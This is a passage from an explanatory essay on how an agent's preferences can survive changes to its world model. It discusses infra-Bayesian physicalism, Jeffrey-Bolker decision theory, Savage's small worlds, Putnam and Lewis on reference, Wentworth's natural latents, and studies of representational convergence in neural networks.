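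Kosoy explained the trouble with such rules to Filan (2022) in episode *14* of the podcast AXRP. Suppose somebody throws a towel over an AI system's camera. "All my pixels are black" is a short description in the agent's terms, so the agent needs few extra bits to add a clause to its physics under which the laws of nature change whenever this happens. If the clause takes 20 bits, and each extra bit halves a hypothesis's prior probability, the strange hypothesis starts out about a millionth as probable as ordinary physics. No evidence gathered with the camera uncovered can make it any less probable. In the language of particles, describing a towel on a particular camera would take so many bits that the hypothesis would have negligible probability. A map such as ι allows similarly short descriptions of strange hypotheses about the things an agent values. Kosoy and Appel's example is the hypothesis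 that a basic constant of physics doubles if every paperclip is red.

### Valuing computations instead of states

Kosoy and Appel's agents care about which computations the universe carries out and what those computations produce, rather than about physical states. A hypothesis combines beliefs about physics with beliefs about the outputs of programs. Hypotheses can have different sets of physical states, but they all share the same set of programs.

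The *bridge transform* is a procedure for working out which programs a universe runs. It compares how the physical world would look if a program's output were 0 with how it would look if the output were 1. If the world would look the same either way, nothing shows that the universe is running the program. If the two cases could never look alike, the universe is certainly running it. Otherwise, the answer depends on how much the probabilities in the two cases overlap. Suppose a lamp would be on with a probability of 0.2 if the output were 0, and 0.9 if it were 1. The overlap is the smaller probability for each outcome, 0.2 for "on" and 0.1 for "off", or 0.3 in total. The probability that the universe is running the program is therefore at least 0.7.

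The utility function now takes the same kind of input whatever the physics. An agent that replaces particles with fields in its model of the world will revise its beliefs about which programs are running, but its utility function will never receive an unfamiliar type of object. *Non-monotonic infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a 2025 post that extends the theory, points out that different agents' reward functions also share this domain. This makes it easy to say what it means for two agents to want the same thing.

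This is the most direct answer so far to the demand for a total function, and it covers World C because Kosoy and Appel's hypotheses need not include the agent. A universe could run whatever computation constitutes the friend's happiness without running the person's mind, and the utility function would still assign that universe a value. In World B, the forged letters don't affect whether the universe runs the computation for the friend's misery.

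Somebody still has to specify which computation that is. To define a diamond, Kosoy and Appel start with a theory in which the word makes sense, such as classical physics or a simple version of quantum mechanics. The agent then values computations that simulate the theory with plenty of diamonds in it. The possible definitions may agree in our universe and disagree in others, and Kosoy and Appel consider the choice between them a matter of definition. They leave open what to do if the theory involves chance. They think human preferences could work in a similar way, using a "theory of people" implicit in the brain. But nobody has written that theory as a program, and choosing the right program seems to be the pointers problem again. In a review of Wentworth's post, Kosoy also doubts that it is reasonable to apply the framework to humans.

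An agent that values computations must also treat a perfect simulation of something as the thing itself. Kosoy agreed with Filan that such an agent could not distinguish a quantum world containing a computer that simulates classical physics from a classical world containing a computer that simulates quantum physics. AIXI-atomic ignored the diamonds around it because it thought they were simulated, but a physicalist diamond maximiser would accept having only simulated diamonds. Similarly, if the forger in World B ran a perfect simulation of the friend being happy, the computation that the person wanted would be running even though the friend remained miserable.

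In the original theory, an agent cannot even count that misery as making the world worse. Its agents obey a *monotonicity principle*: running an additional program can never make things worse. This is because a more detailed description of the universe might always reveal further computations, so an agent can be certain that a program is running but never that it isn't. Infra-Bayesian agents judge each option by the worst case their beliefs allow. If an agent wanted a program not to run, the worst case would always be that the program was running anyway, and nothing the agent did could change that.

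World D shows how much this decides in advance. Kosoy told Filan that the number of identical copies of a mind is not well defined, because nobody can say whether a computer with thicker wires runs more copies of a program. The friend's 997 identical contented copies therefore count once. The three miserable copies count for nothing or in the world's favour, because additional programs cannot make the world worse. The two ideal thinkers disagreed about whether to count identical minds separately, but both thought misery was bad.

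Kosoy and Appel regard the principle as the most objectionable feature of their theory, because people can imagine worlds that are worse than nothing. Their preferred explanation is that humans are not perfect physicalists. A comment posted about a year later under *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* still calls the principle the strongest objection, and says that every known solution requires accepting a strange philosophical conclusion.

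*Non-monotonic infra-Bayesian physicalism* removes the restriction with a more conservative bridge transform. It sets aside the possibility that every program might be running unnoticed, and keeps only the beliefs in which the universe runs as few computations as its physics allows. An agent can then believe that a miserable mind does not exist, and want things to stay that way. Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar change but saw it as an unsatisfying shortcut. They worried that a more detailed description of the same world would no longer simply add to the agent's existing beliefs, which they expected would make learning harder.

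### Written models and neutral criteria

Each of these methods needs a formal description as input. De Blanc's program reads two complete sets of matrices, Kosoy's construction starts from a finished ontological model and reward function, and a physicalist agent needs a program that defines what it values. Nobody has such a description for a human being. As Wentworth notes in *The Pointers Problem*, an observer sees only a person's behaviour and perhaps the brain that produces it, and people's reports about their own models are incomplete and unreliable. The observer also cannot tell from behaviour how much a person values the happiness of strangers whom their choices will never affect. An old utility function reconstructed from behaviour would therefore have gaps, and φ would carry them over into the new model.

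Even when both models are fully written out, they don't determine what counts as a good translation. De Blanc's criterion does not include U, so an agent that wants the right end of the corridor gets the same φ as one that wants square 2. The criterion also gives every state equal weight, so a mistake about a square the agent would never visit counts as much as the same mistake about its goal. A programmer could give more weight to the distinctions that matter to the agent, but would first have to know which ones those are. Kosoy's prior has a similar limitation if it ranks interpretation maps by simplicity.

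Suppose the agent wanted to stand on square 2 because there was a window above it, and the only window in the longer corridor turns out to be above the middle square. Anyone who knew the agent's reason would now give the middle square a value of 1 and square 2 a value of 0. But comparing the two models could not produce that answer, because neither includes a window.

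## Defining preferences without complete world states

Composition, idealisation and translation are all attempts to find a function that takes a complete description of the world, or of some model of it, and returns a value. Someone who wants a distant friend to be happy never has such a description. People are part of the world they reason about, and Demski and Garrabrant point out in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that such agents have to rely on models small enough to fit inside the world. Perhaps nobody can find the function because people don't need one to have preferences.

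Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, argues for something close to this. Demski rejects a view called *reductive utility*, which has three tenets. First, a rational agent's beliefs are about worlds, each of which is a possible physical configuration of the universe. Second, the agent's preferences are a utility function that gives each world a number. Third, that function is computable, so a program given any world's description can return its utility to any desired precision in finite time. Demski had not seen anyone defend all three tenets in print and worried about attacking a straw man, but one reviewer of the post, Ben Pace, admitted to having held the view.

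On this view, the utility function must do everything f does. If the world consists of quarks and the agent cares about beauty and consciousness, the function must include a detector for each. Someone who knew every physical fact could not be uncertain about how good the world was.

Requiring utility functions to be computable rules out some simple preferences. Suppose that pressing a button, on any day, is worth 10, and never pressing it is worth −10. We can write each world as an endless string of digits with a 1 for the day of the press, so that 0001000… is a world where it happens on the fourth day. A program reading the string can return 10 when it finds a 1. But if the string is all zeros, the program will read forever without returning −10, because a 1 might always come next, so the utility function is not computable.

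### Desirability without worlds

Demski's alternative comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who published *The Logic of Decision* in 1965, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, who supplied the axioms. In the *Jeffrey-Bolker* theory, beliefs and preferences both apply to propositions that the agent can think about, whether they concern chairs or quarks. The agent can negate propositions and join them with "and" or "or". A world would be a proposition specific enough to settle every question. The theory does not need such propositions, and Bolker's axioms exclude them, because under those axioms every proposition can be split into more detailed ones.

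Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, explains the idea using Savage's example of a refreshing swim with friends. Savage treated the swim as an outcome with a value of its own. But a swimmer may get cramp and even drown, so how much you want the swim depends on how likely you think these things are. The same is true of almost anything else you might want.

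Suppose that A₁ and A₂ cannot both be true, and that A is true exactly when one of them is. Jeffrey's averaging rule for the *desirability* U and probability P is then

U(A) = [P(A₁)·U(A₁) + P(A₂)·U(A₂)] / P(A)

Jeffrey often gave necessary truths a desirability of 0, so that positive numbers mean good news and negative numbers mean bad news. His averaging rule implies that "A₁ or A₂" is never better than both A₁ and A₂ or worse than both. In an example from *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* (Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein, 2025), somebody who prefers the Museum of Jurassic Technology to the Getty Museum should rank a visit to one or the other between the two.

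The agent can now decide when to press the button without inspecting an endless string. Suppose it thinks it has a 40% chance of pressing the button on the first day, 20% on the second, 10% on the third and so on, which leaves 20% for never. Its prospects are worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. If two days go by without a press, the probability of "never" rises to 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, and the value falls to 0. Pressing the button now is worth 10 on any day, so the agent presses it immediately.

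### What coherence leaves open

Suppose "my friend is happy" has a desirability of 6 for a person who has never considered that minds might merge. Someone then explains the possibility. The person decides that if the friend is happy, there is a 0.75 probability that the friend still has a separate mind and a 0.25 probability that the friend has merged with a stranger. Let x be the desirability of the friend being happy and separate, and y that of the friend being happy and merged. Jeffrey's rule requires that

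0.75x + 0.25y = 6

| x (separate) | y (merged) | What the person thinks of a merger |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | It makes no difference |
| 8 | 0 | It removes everything good about the news |
| 4 | 12 | It is a great improvement |

Any other pair with y = 24 − 3x would also be coherent. Coherence therefore limits how the person's values can extend to the new distinction, but it doesn't determine whether they should welcome a merger. It doesn't require the person to keep the original 6 either. If they think it over and settle on 8 and −4, the average is 5, so they must change the 6, one of the new values or the probabilities, and coherence doesn't determine which.

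The 6 depends on the person's beliefs as well as their wants. Suppose the value of the friend being happy is 8 without a merger and 0 with one, and the person comes to think that a merger has a probability of 0.75. The desirability of "my friend is happy" falls to 2, although the person's attitude to mergers has not changed. Describing the friend's situation in more detail would not separate wants from beliefs, because in Bolker's version every description can be divided into more specific ones. As Broome notes, no proposition has a utility that is independent of judgements about probability.

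Even the probability of 0.75 is partly a matter of convention if all we have is the person's ranking of propositions. Suppose the values are 8 and 0 and every desirability is above −8. The same ranking then fits someone who gives the two cases probabilities of 6/7 and 1/7 and values them at 4 and 0. In the discussion of *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, one participant mentions that we could make the probabilities unique by either allowing desirabilities with no upper or lower limit or asking the agent directly which propositions are more likely.

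### A world the person knows is not actual

This theory can account for World B because "my friend is happy and wrote these letters" and "my friend is miserable and somebody forged these letters" are different propositions. The person can prefer the first even if they will never know which is true. The theory can also account for a will, because "I have died and my friend has received the money" describes a possible future that the person can value now.

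The Jeffrey-Bolker theory gives desirabilities only to propositions with a probability above zero, because its averaging rule would otherwise divide by zero. So although anyone can understand World C ("my friend is happy and I never existed"), somebody who is certain that they exist has no desirability for it, or for the world where they never existed and the friend is wretched. The theory therefore can't represent a preference about how the friend's life would go if the person had never existed, although it can represent preferences about the friend's life after the person's death.

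Herrmann and colleagues regard the restriction as an advantage, which they call *austerity*, because a theory shouldn't force an agent to rank things she considers impossible. A reader replied that austerity has a weird relationship with counterfactuals. The answer was that many counterfactual judgements are about the future. Suppose you choose one of two rooms, find it empty, and learn that the other contained $100. Thinking "I should have chosen the other room" may be a way of learning which room to choose next time. This explanation is plausible for rooms, but nobody will ever have to make a choice in a world where they never existed, so a preference about C can't be a lesson for next time. The person could avoid the problem by being very slightly unsure that they exist, but it would be odd if caring about a friend required that.

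### Choosing by differences

An agent could also have a utility function that covers the whole world without ever calculating its value. *The Pointers Problem* describes such an agent, whose model works like a computer program that computes each part only when it is needed. Such a program can store an infinite list in little memory by keeping a rule for generating the entries and calculating only the ones it needs. Similarly, a person's model can imply the existence of strangers they will never think about, and their utility function can depend on whether those strangers are happy.

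Choosing between two acts requires only the difference between their utilities. Suppose that utility is a sum,

u = f₁(X₁) + f₂(X₂) + f₃(X₃) + …

where X₁ is a brother's health, X₂ is the happiness of a stranger abroad and X₃ is the friend's mood. The person can telephone the friend, which would make the third term 6, or send a card, which would make it 4. If neither act affects anything else, all the other terms have the same total, T, in both cases. The telephone call is better by (T + 6) − (T + 4) = 2, and the person doesn't need to know T. Programmers call this sort of economy *lazy evaluation*.

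Defining preferences without complete world states matches how people usually decide. In a comment on Demski's post, Wentworth describes a general who cannot calculate the probability of winning a war but can tell that some orders would improve it. Someone who sees a $100 bill on the ground can pick it up without first deciding what to buy with it.

The shortcut is simplest when utility is a sum. *Separability*, a textbook chapter on decision theory, considers an agent whose basic desires concern ten logically independent propositions. These can be true or false in 1,024 combinations, each of which might need its own number. If utility is additive, we need at most twenty numbers, one for the truth and one for the falsity of each proposition. But people's desires often interact. If the friend's good mood is worth 6 when the friend has a separate mind but nothing after a merger, the person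 has to find out about mergers before they can value the telephone call.

Demski raises a different difficulty, which is where the local values come from. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, learns from the results of finished games to estimate how good an unfinished position is. So one could still argue that an agent has to be able to score some complete outcomes before it can have reliable shortcuts, but nobody gets a final score for the state of the world.

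Lazy evaluation also doesn't explain how the map connects to the world. X₃ is supposed to be the friend's actual mood, not the person's estimate of it, and something must tie X₃ to that particular friend. If the friend has been copied a thousand times, the person cannot compute a difference in X₃ until they know whose mood X₃ is.

### Small worlds

Savage also avoided complete worlds, by applying his theory to *small worlds*, simplified versions of a decision that leave out most of what might happen. His example is a cook deciding whether to break another egg into an omelette. A small world is useful only if it leads to the same choice as the more detailed problem it summarises.

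Broome's swimming example shows how the two can differ. Suppose that tomorrow is equally likely to be sunny or rainy, and that staying at home is worth 1. A swim is worth 10 without cramp and −40 with it. The probability of cramp is 2% on a sunny day, when the water is warm, and 20% on a rainy day, when it is cold. The swim is worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 40 = 9 in the sun and 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 0 in the rain. A small world with a single outcome called "swim" would have to give it one value, and the natural choice is the average, 4.5.

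| Plan | Value in the small world | Value in the detailed problem |
|---|---|---|
| Swim whatever the weather | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Swim if it is sunny, otherwise stay at home | 2.75 | 5 |

An agent using the small world would choose to swim in the rain, which is a mistake. Replacing "swim" with "warm swim" and "cold swim" would fix it, but we know that water temperature matters only because we looked at the detailed problem, and that problem may leave out something else. Demski thinks a full account of human reasoning must explain how people extend a small world when it proves too small, and how they keep their various small worlds consistent. For Demski, this leads back to the Jeffrey-Bolker theory, in which every description can be refined further and the averaging rule connects the coarse descriptions to the fine ones.

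Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, is less worried about finding the correct small world, and thinks people construct small worlds and their probabilities and preferences within them. Calculating expected utility is then an argument by analogy, which compares a person's decision to a gambler's in a game of pure chance. The analogy may be good or bad, and sometimes another kind of argument is better. If Shafer is right, the person's coarse preference about the friend may not summarise detailed preferences about mergers, because the person may not have any.

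Herrmann and colleagues favour Jeffrey and Bolker's theory over Savage's. Savage's theory requires an agent to rank absurd plans, such as one where rain leads to nuclear war and dry weather leads to an alien attack. It also keeps acts separate from states, so the agent cannot assign a probability to "I will pick up the pen". Jeffrey and Bolker treat that sentence as a proposition like any other, so the agent can assign it a probability. One commenter replied that Savage's theory could represent the agent's own acts if we stretched the definitions of "state" and "action". The commenter added that Jeffrey and Bolker's theory requires an agent to report preferences over a more structured and theory-laden set of objects.

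Readers of Demski's post disagreed about which theory is closer to how people think. Alex Mennen objected that when people judge an action, they consider what might happen, how likely it is and how good it would be, and that using the Jeffrey-Bolker theory seems to mean pretending they did none of this. Pace reported no separate step of judging an outcome after picturing it. For Pace, picturing an evening of video games with a bored friend was already judging it, and the judgement changed when the picture did. Demski replied to Mennen that an agent can still re-estimate a proposition's value by splitting the proposition into parts, valuing each part and averaging the values.

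### Becoming aware of new possibilities

In the standard Jeffrey-Bolker theory, the set of propositions is fixed and the agent ranks all of them except the impossible one. So a person who satisfied the axioms would have had a view about happy merged friends before hearing of mergers. To describe someone who learns of a new possibility, we have to let the set grow and decide what should stay the same when it does.

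In *Reverse Bayesianism* (2013), the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed an answer for agents like Savage's. They hold the agent's attitude to risk fixed, so the ranking of lotteries does not depend on which acts the agent is aware of. They also preserve the relative probabilities of the old possibilities. Suppose the person who receives cheerful letters assigns a probability of 0.8 to the friend being happy and 0.2 to the friend being miserable. The person then realises that the friend may have died and that somebody else may be writing, and gives this a probability of 0.1. The old probabilities shrink to 0.72 and 0.18, and their ratio is still 4 to 1. The rule does not determine the 0.1 or how bad the new outcome is.

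Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argued in 2021 that rationality does not always require people to preserve such ratios. A new idea can change how somebody should read their old evidence. Suppose what occurs to the person is that the letters might be forgeries, with a probability of 0.3. If they are genuine, the friend is happy with a probability of 0.8, as before. If they are forged, they are no evidence either way, and the person puts the probability at 0.5. Overall it is now

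0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71

The ratio of happy to miserable has fallen from 4:1 to about 2.4:1. We could defend the rule by saying that the old possibilities were "happy, with genuine letters" and "miserable, with genuine letters", whose ratio is still 4:1. But the person had never thought about forgery, so it is unclear whether genuine letters were part of their old beliefs.

Values have the same ambiguity. The 6 for "my friend is happy" may have applied to happiness of any kind, or only to the happiness of a separate mind, the only kind the person had considered. In the second case, keeping the 6 fixed makes x equal to 6 and leaves y open, so the overall desirability of the friend's happiness may change.

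Some people expect to be surprised, so Karni and Vierø (2016) let an agent assign a probability to discovering consequences it cannot yet imagine, and a utility to whatever they turn out to be. If a plan's foreseeable consequences are worth 6, but it has a 10% chance of leading to something unimagined with a utility of −5, its value is 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 5 = 4.9. This could explain why a cautious person avoids unfamiliar options, but the person can't use it to judge a merger once they know what one is.

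### Neither sufficient nor necessary

Kosoy agrees with Demski that an agent shouldn't have to define its preferences in terms of microscopic physics. But in her review of *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, she argues that the Jeffrey-Bolker theory is not enough to solve the problem, because it doesn't specify the language in which an agent forms its propositions or how observations should change their desirability. She also argues that the theory isn't necessary, since her own theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, handles changes in physics while keeping a utility function, although it has drawbacks of its own.

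She also doubts that giving up worlds makes the button problem computable. Suppose the button goes down on the day a randomly chosen computer program finishes running, if it ever does. We can easily simulate this day by day. But the probability that the button ever goes down is *Chaitin's constant*, which no program can compute, so the agent cannot compute how desirable its situation is either. Preferences like this can also leave an agent with no best option. If pressing the button on day n were worth 10 − 1/n, it would always be better to wait another day, but waiting forever would be the worst choice.

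Demski accepts that there may be no best option, and would settle for a limit on how much the agent loses. Demski's preferred version of the theory uses *logical induction*, a method that treats an agent's estimates as prices in a market where persistently inconsistent traders lose their money. Demski concedes that such an agent might put off pressing the button forever while still coherently believing that it would eventually press it.

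In reply to another critic, Demski admitted that the post had not made much of a case against utility functions in general. It had shown only that one view of them has an alternative that may be more useful. Demski still defended the idea that people never finish imagining a world. We can add atoms and quarks to our picture of a table without changing the rest, and we can always imagine some further fact. On this view, even "there is nothing else", the statement Chalmers needed to complete his description of a world, is one more proposition to add.

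Demski and Kosoy also disagree about how much a theory of preferences should explain. Demski imagines trying to combine the values of two vocabularies, one from classical economics, in which only individuals have utility, and one from hippies, in which people and places have good or bad energy. The vocabularies mostly describe different things, so averaging them will not work, and Demski thinks the philosophical work of combining them might never end. Kosoy asks why anyone should expect a mathematical theory of rationality to do this. She replies that human preferences are only partly coherent and change over time. She would treat the way they change as a fact about people that an AI system has to learn.

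## Relying on structure in the world to fix what concepts refer to

Assigning a desirability to "my friend is happy" is of little use unless something determines who the friend is and what counts as happy. The Jeffrey-Bolker theory assumes this is already determined. Approaches that use ideal thinkers, interpretation maps or programs that define diamonds would all rely on the person or the designer to determine it. Perhaps structure in the world can determine some of it instead.

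Trees grow in many places on Earth, and examining one teaches you something about the rest. Wentworth suggests in *The Pointers Problem* that even an alien with a radically different model of the world could recognise this pattern, because it helps anyone make predictions. If so, the human and alien concepts match without anyone having to write a function from one to the other. World C also becomes easier to handle, because the friend in C fits the same patterns as people here, even though the person who cares about the friend is missing.

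### The pointers problem in full

Wentworth states the problem for an idealised agent that stands in for a human being. Its model is a network of variables, X, with arrows running from causes to effects. The agent is Bayesian, which means that it gives probabilities to the possible values of these variables and revises them by the rules of probability as it makes observations. It then chooses the action a with the highest value of

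E[u(X) | do(a)],

the utility it expects if it does a. Wentworth places the agent outside the world it models, to leave aside the complications of being part of it. Most of the variables in X are latent, and so are most of the inputs to u.

Keeping a genocide out of the news would raise the agent's estimate of its utility but not the utility itself. A helper that wants to raise the utility itself has to find out what the inputs to u are, and Wentworth describes three ways this search can fail. A latent variable may correspond to nothing in the physical world or in the helper's own model, as with the concept of a perpetual-motion machine. The agent may never have estimated the variable, as with the happiness of strangers it never thinks about. Or the agent's observations may not be enough to determine the variable's value.

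The agent's model may also predict badly. If the helper adopts that model, every input to u is well defined, but plans based on the model will go wrong wherever it is inaccurate. If the helper uses a better model, its plans are more likely to work, but the variables that u depends on may be missing from it. The helper's designer can improve the helper's model but can't choose the agent's. Wentworth compares learning someone's values without knowing what those values take as inputs to learning to imitate a text-search program without access to any text.

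Asking how accurate the agent's model is doesn't help much, because accuracy normally means predicting observations well, and here we want to know how well the model estimates latent variables. An estimate can be good or bad only if there is something for it to match. The helper therefore needs to know which latent variables correspond to anything, and what they correspond to. Wentworth thinks the conceptual difficulty lies in establishing what a variable refers to, not in valuing it, so it arises for "tree" as much as for "happiness".

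### Making false beliefs come out true

Philosophers of language had argued about a similar problem decades earlier. Hilary Putnam claimed in *Models and Reality* (1980) and *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) that even if everything a person believes were true, this would not determine what their words refer to.

Suppose that Ann and Ben are happy and Carla is not. We can reinterpret the language so that "Ann" refers to Ben, "Ben" to Carla and "Carla" to Ann, while "happy" applies to Ben and Carla. "Ann is happy" is still true, because "Ann" now refers to Ben and "happy" applies to him. "Carla is happy" is still false. For three people there are 3! = 6 such schemes, counting the ordinary one, and for twenty there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸.

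This kind of shuffling doesn't affect the wish about the friend. If we make a matching change in every possible world, "my friend is happy" remains true in exactly the same worlds. Anyone who ranks worlds by whether that sentence is true will get the same ranking, whatever the individual words refer to.

Putnam's stronger argument relies on a result from mathematical logic that every consistent theory has some interpretation on which it is true. If the world contains enough objects, the theory can be interpreted as being about them. In World B, the person believes that the letters came from an old schoolfriend who is happy. On one interpretation, "my friend" refers to the forger, who did write the letters and is delighted with the fee, and "went to school with" applies to whichever pairs of people make the person's other beliefs about the friend true. The person then believes nothing false,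 so nobody has deceived them. If this interpretation were as good as the ordinary one, World B would fulfil the wish as well as World A does.

David Lewis replied that some interpretations are better than others because some properties are more natural than others (*New Work for a Theory of Universals*, 1983; *Putnam's Paradox*, 1984). Things that share a natural property resemble each other in ways that affect what they do. The pairs that the new interpretation assigns to "went to school with" have nothing in common except that choosing them makes the person's beliefs true. The ordinary interpretation makes some of those beliefs false, but it is better because it uses a far more natural relation. Chalmers drew on this idea when he suggested that naturalness might settle what a person's dispositions leave open.

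Putnam objected that any such proposal just adds one more sentence to the theory. If somebody writes "words refer to natural properties where possible", a sceptic can reinterpret "refer" and "natural" along with everything else. Lewis thought this missed the point, because the constraint applies whether or not anyone states or believes it. For him, some properties are more natural than others whatever people think, and an interpretation that ignores this is wrong even if it makes the sentence about natural properties true.

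I think most readers would agree that Lewis has the stronger argument in this exchange, but his standard of naturalness is hard to apply to the things people value.

Lewis based his standard of naturalness on physics. Mass and charge are among the most natural properties, and other properties are less natural the longer their definitions in those terms have to be. A definition of happiness in terms of particles would be enormous, and many slightly different definitions would be about as long. Lewis's standard can therefore rule out the forger, but it may not distinguish between similar candidates for happiness.

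### Latent variables that survive translation

Temperature has a long definition in terms of particles, but it is useful to anybody who needs to predict how a gas behaves. Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis* is that most human concepts are useful in this way because they summarise the information in one part of the world that is relevant far away, and that a wide range of minds converge on approximately the same summaries.

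*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a theorem about when two minds must share a concept. The paper starts from a problem associated with the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, that two models can make exactly the same testable predictions with completely different internal structures. Suppose Alice and Bob both predict two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂. Alice's model explains them with a latent variable Λᴬ, and Bob's with Λᴮ. The theorem gives conditions under which Alice can be sure that Λᴬ is a function of Λᴮ, so that anyone who knew the value of Λᴮ could work out the value of Λᴬ.

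The answer depends on two conditions. A latent variable Λ satisfies *mediation* if X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know its value:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

It satisfies *redundancy* if each set of observations is enough to determine it without the other:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

A *natural latent* satisfies both.

Take a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, though nobody knows this yet. Somebody flips it 1,000 times. Let X₁ be the first 500 flips and X₂ the last 500. If the first half contains 350 heads, we should expect about 350 in the second half too, so the halves are not independent. But once we know the bias, the first half tells us nothing more about the second. The bias therefore mediates between them. It is also approximately redundant, because either half is enough to estimate it. The typical error in an estimate from 500 flips is

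√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 0.02,

so each half will usually put the bias within a few percentage points of 70%. (Wentworth and Lorell describe the same arrangement with 1,000 rolls of a die.)

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to the observations, and that each of their latent variables mediates between X₁ and X₂. Then Alice can guarantee that Λᴬ is a function of Λᴮ, whatever variable Bob uses, if and only if Λᴬ is a natural latent.

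A natural latent is enough because X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λᴮ, which means Λᴮ must contain anything the two halves have in common. Both halves reveal the bias, so Λᴮ must reveal it as well.

Suppose that Bob has no concept of bias and uses the complete list of the first 500 flips as his latent variable. This satisfies mediation, since anyone who has the list already knows X₁. Alice can still recover the bias from Bob's variable by counting heads. If her own variable had combined the bias with the colour of the coin, she could not have recovered the colour. Bob might equally have used the last 500 flips, so Alice can be sure of recovering her variable from his only if each half of the flips determines it.

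Real concepts rarely meet these conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell allow for errors, which they measure in bits. If mediation fails by at most ε₁ bits and redundancy by at most ε₂, then Λᴮ leaves at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Λᴬ. In their worked example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely beforehand. She flips it 1,000 times and records whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the result of the first, nearly all of it from coins that are almost fair. Mediation holds exactly, so the coin's bias leaves at most 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's result, compared with 1 bit for the flip of a fair coin.

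De Blanc's agent, which wanted to keep a region at a particular temperature, is a promising case for this approach. In a gas at equilibrium, any sizeable chunk gives about the same estimate of the temperature, and once we know the temperature, the details of one chunk reveal almost nothing about a distant one. Temperature is therefore an approximate natural latent. If the agent's new quantum model makes the same predictions about two such chunks as the old one and explains what the chunks have in common, we must be able to recover the temperature from it, even if none of its variables is called temperature.

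### What the theorem leaves out

The guarantee applies only where both models make the same predictions, so it does not help with the side of Wentworth's dilemma where the helper wants a new model because the agent's old one predicts badly. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use natural latents to make their concepts compatible with future theories, but only for the parts of the world that the old theory predicts correctly.

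Alice and Bob must also agree on how to divide their observations into X₁ and X₂, and Bob's latent variable must account for everything that connects X₁ to X₂. Even then, the theorem shows only that a translation exists, not what it is. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that two people trying to communicate would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

Some pairs of observations have no natural latent. An exact one requires a feature that X₁ and X₂ are certain to share and that accounts for all the dependence between them. The distant friend's mood may fall well short of this. Suppose the friend is equally likely to be happy or miserable, X₁ is the mood described in the letters, and X₂ is the mood a visitor would find. The visitor is always right, but the letters are wrong 5% of the time. The letters then leave 0.29 bits of uncertainty about the mood, so another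 model that explains the same evidence might leave up to 0.57 bits. If the letters are wrong 20% of the time, the limit rises to 1.44 bits. That limit guarantees nothing, because someone who knew nothing about the friend would have only 1 bit of uncertainty about the mood.

Other evidence might work better, such as the friend's sleep, expression and conversation in two different weeks of a long depression, which could each reveal the mood quite reliably. The approach works best for things that leave many separate traces, but people often care about things that leave few, such as whether someone who disappeared was frightened at the end.

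Neither mediation nor redundancy depends on what Alice wants. In World D, all thousand copies of the friend remember the same childhood, so any modeller who studied a few of them could infer their common origin. That origin would be a natural latent, but the person could not learn from it how much each copy's happiness should count.

### Do different learners form the same concepts?

Wentworth and Lorell think that minds share many concepts in practice. Babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have largely worked out its possible meanings before they heard it. Wentworth and Lorell also cite research on artificial neural networks, which have the advantage that researchers can look inside them.

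The best-known claim of this kind is the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as neural networks become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whether they learn from images, text or something else. To test this, Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. A vision model converted each picture into a list of numbers, and a language model did the same with each caption. For each picture-caption pair, they found the ten nearest neighbours in each model and counted how many were the same. The overlap was greater for more capable language models.

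In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that the size of a model can inflate some measures of similarity. Longer lists of numbers can make unrelated models look alike, and models with more layers offer more chances of finding a pair of layers that match. To correct for this, they shuffled the data so that pictures no longer matched their captions, and recorded the score that chance alone could produce. If shuffled data can score 0.4, for example, a raw score of 0.5 becomes (0.5 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 0.17.

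Gröger and colleagues tested 204 pairs of vision and language models. A measure that compares the models' similarities across all items had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's ability before the correction and 0.45 after it. For the overlap between nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which items are close to each other, but not on how far apart the items are.

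A vision model and a language model may share nearest neighbours only because the collection is small. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a car in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026). In a small collection, both models may pick the only other car. In a large one, the vision model may pick a car in the same pose while the language model picks a caption about the same make of car. The vision and language models they tested shared an average of 1.35 of their ten nearest neighbours in a collection of 1,024 items, and 0.08 in a collection of 15 million. In the larger collection, pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still shared between 3.5 and 6.2.

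When Koepke and colleagues let the number of neighbours grow with the collection, keeping it at 1% of the total, the overlap between vision and language models remained stable. The models therefore agree on broad categories but arrange the items within each category differently. Longer captions increased the overlap only up to about 100 to 250 words. The link between a language model's ability and its closeness to the vision models also weakened. Among 55 language models, recent ones that did better on reasoning tests were not correspondingly closer.

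*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputes the claim that convergence is only local. It compares, across models, the shortest network of links that joins all the items, and finds that more capable models agree more on which links the network contains. Agreement weakens when the links must also have similar lengths.

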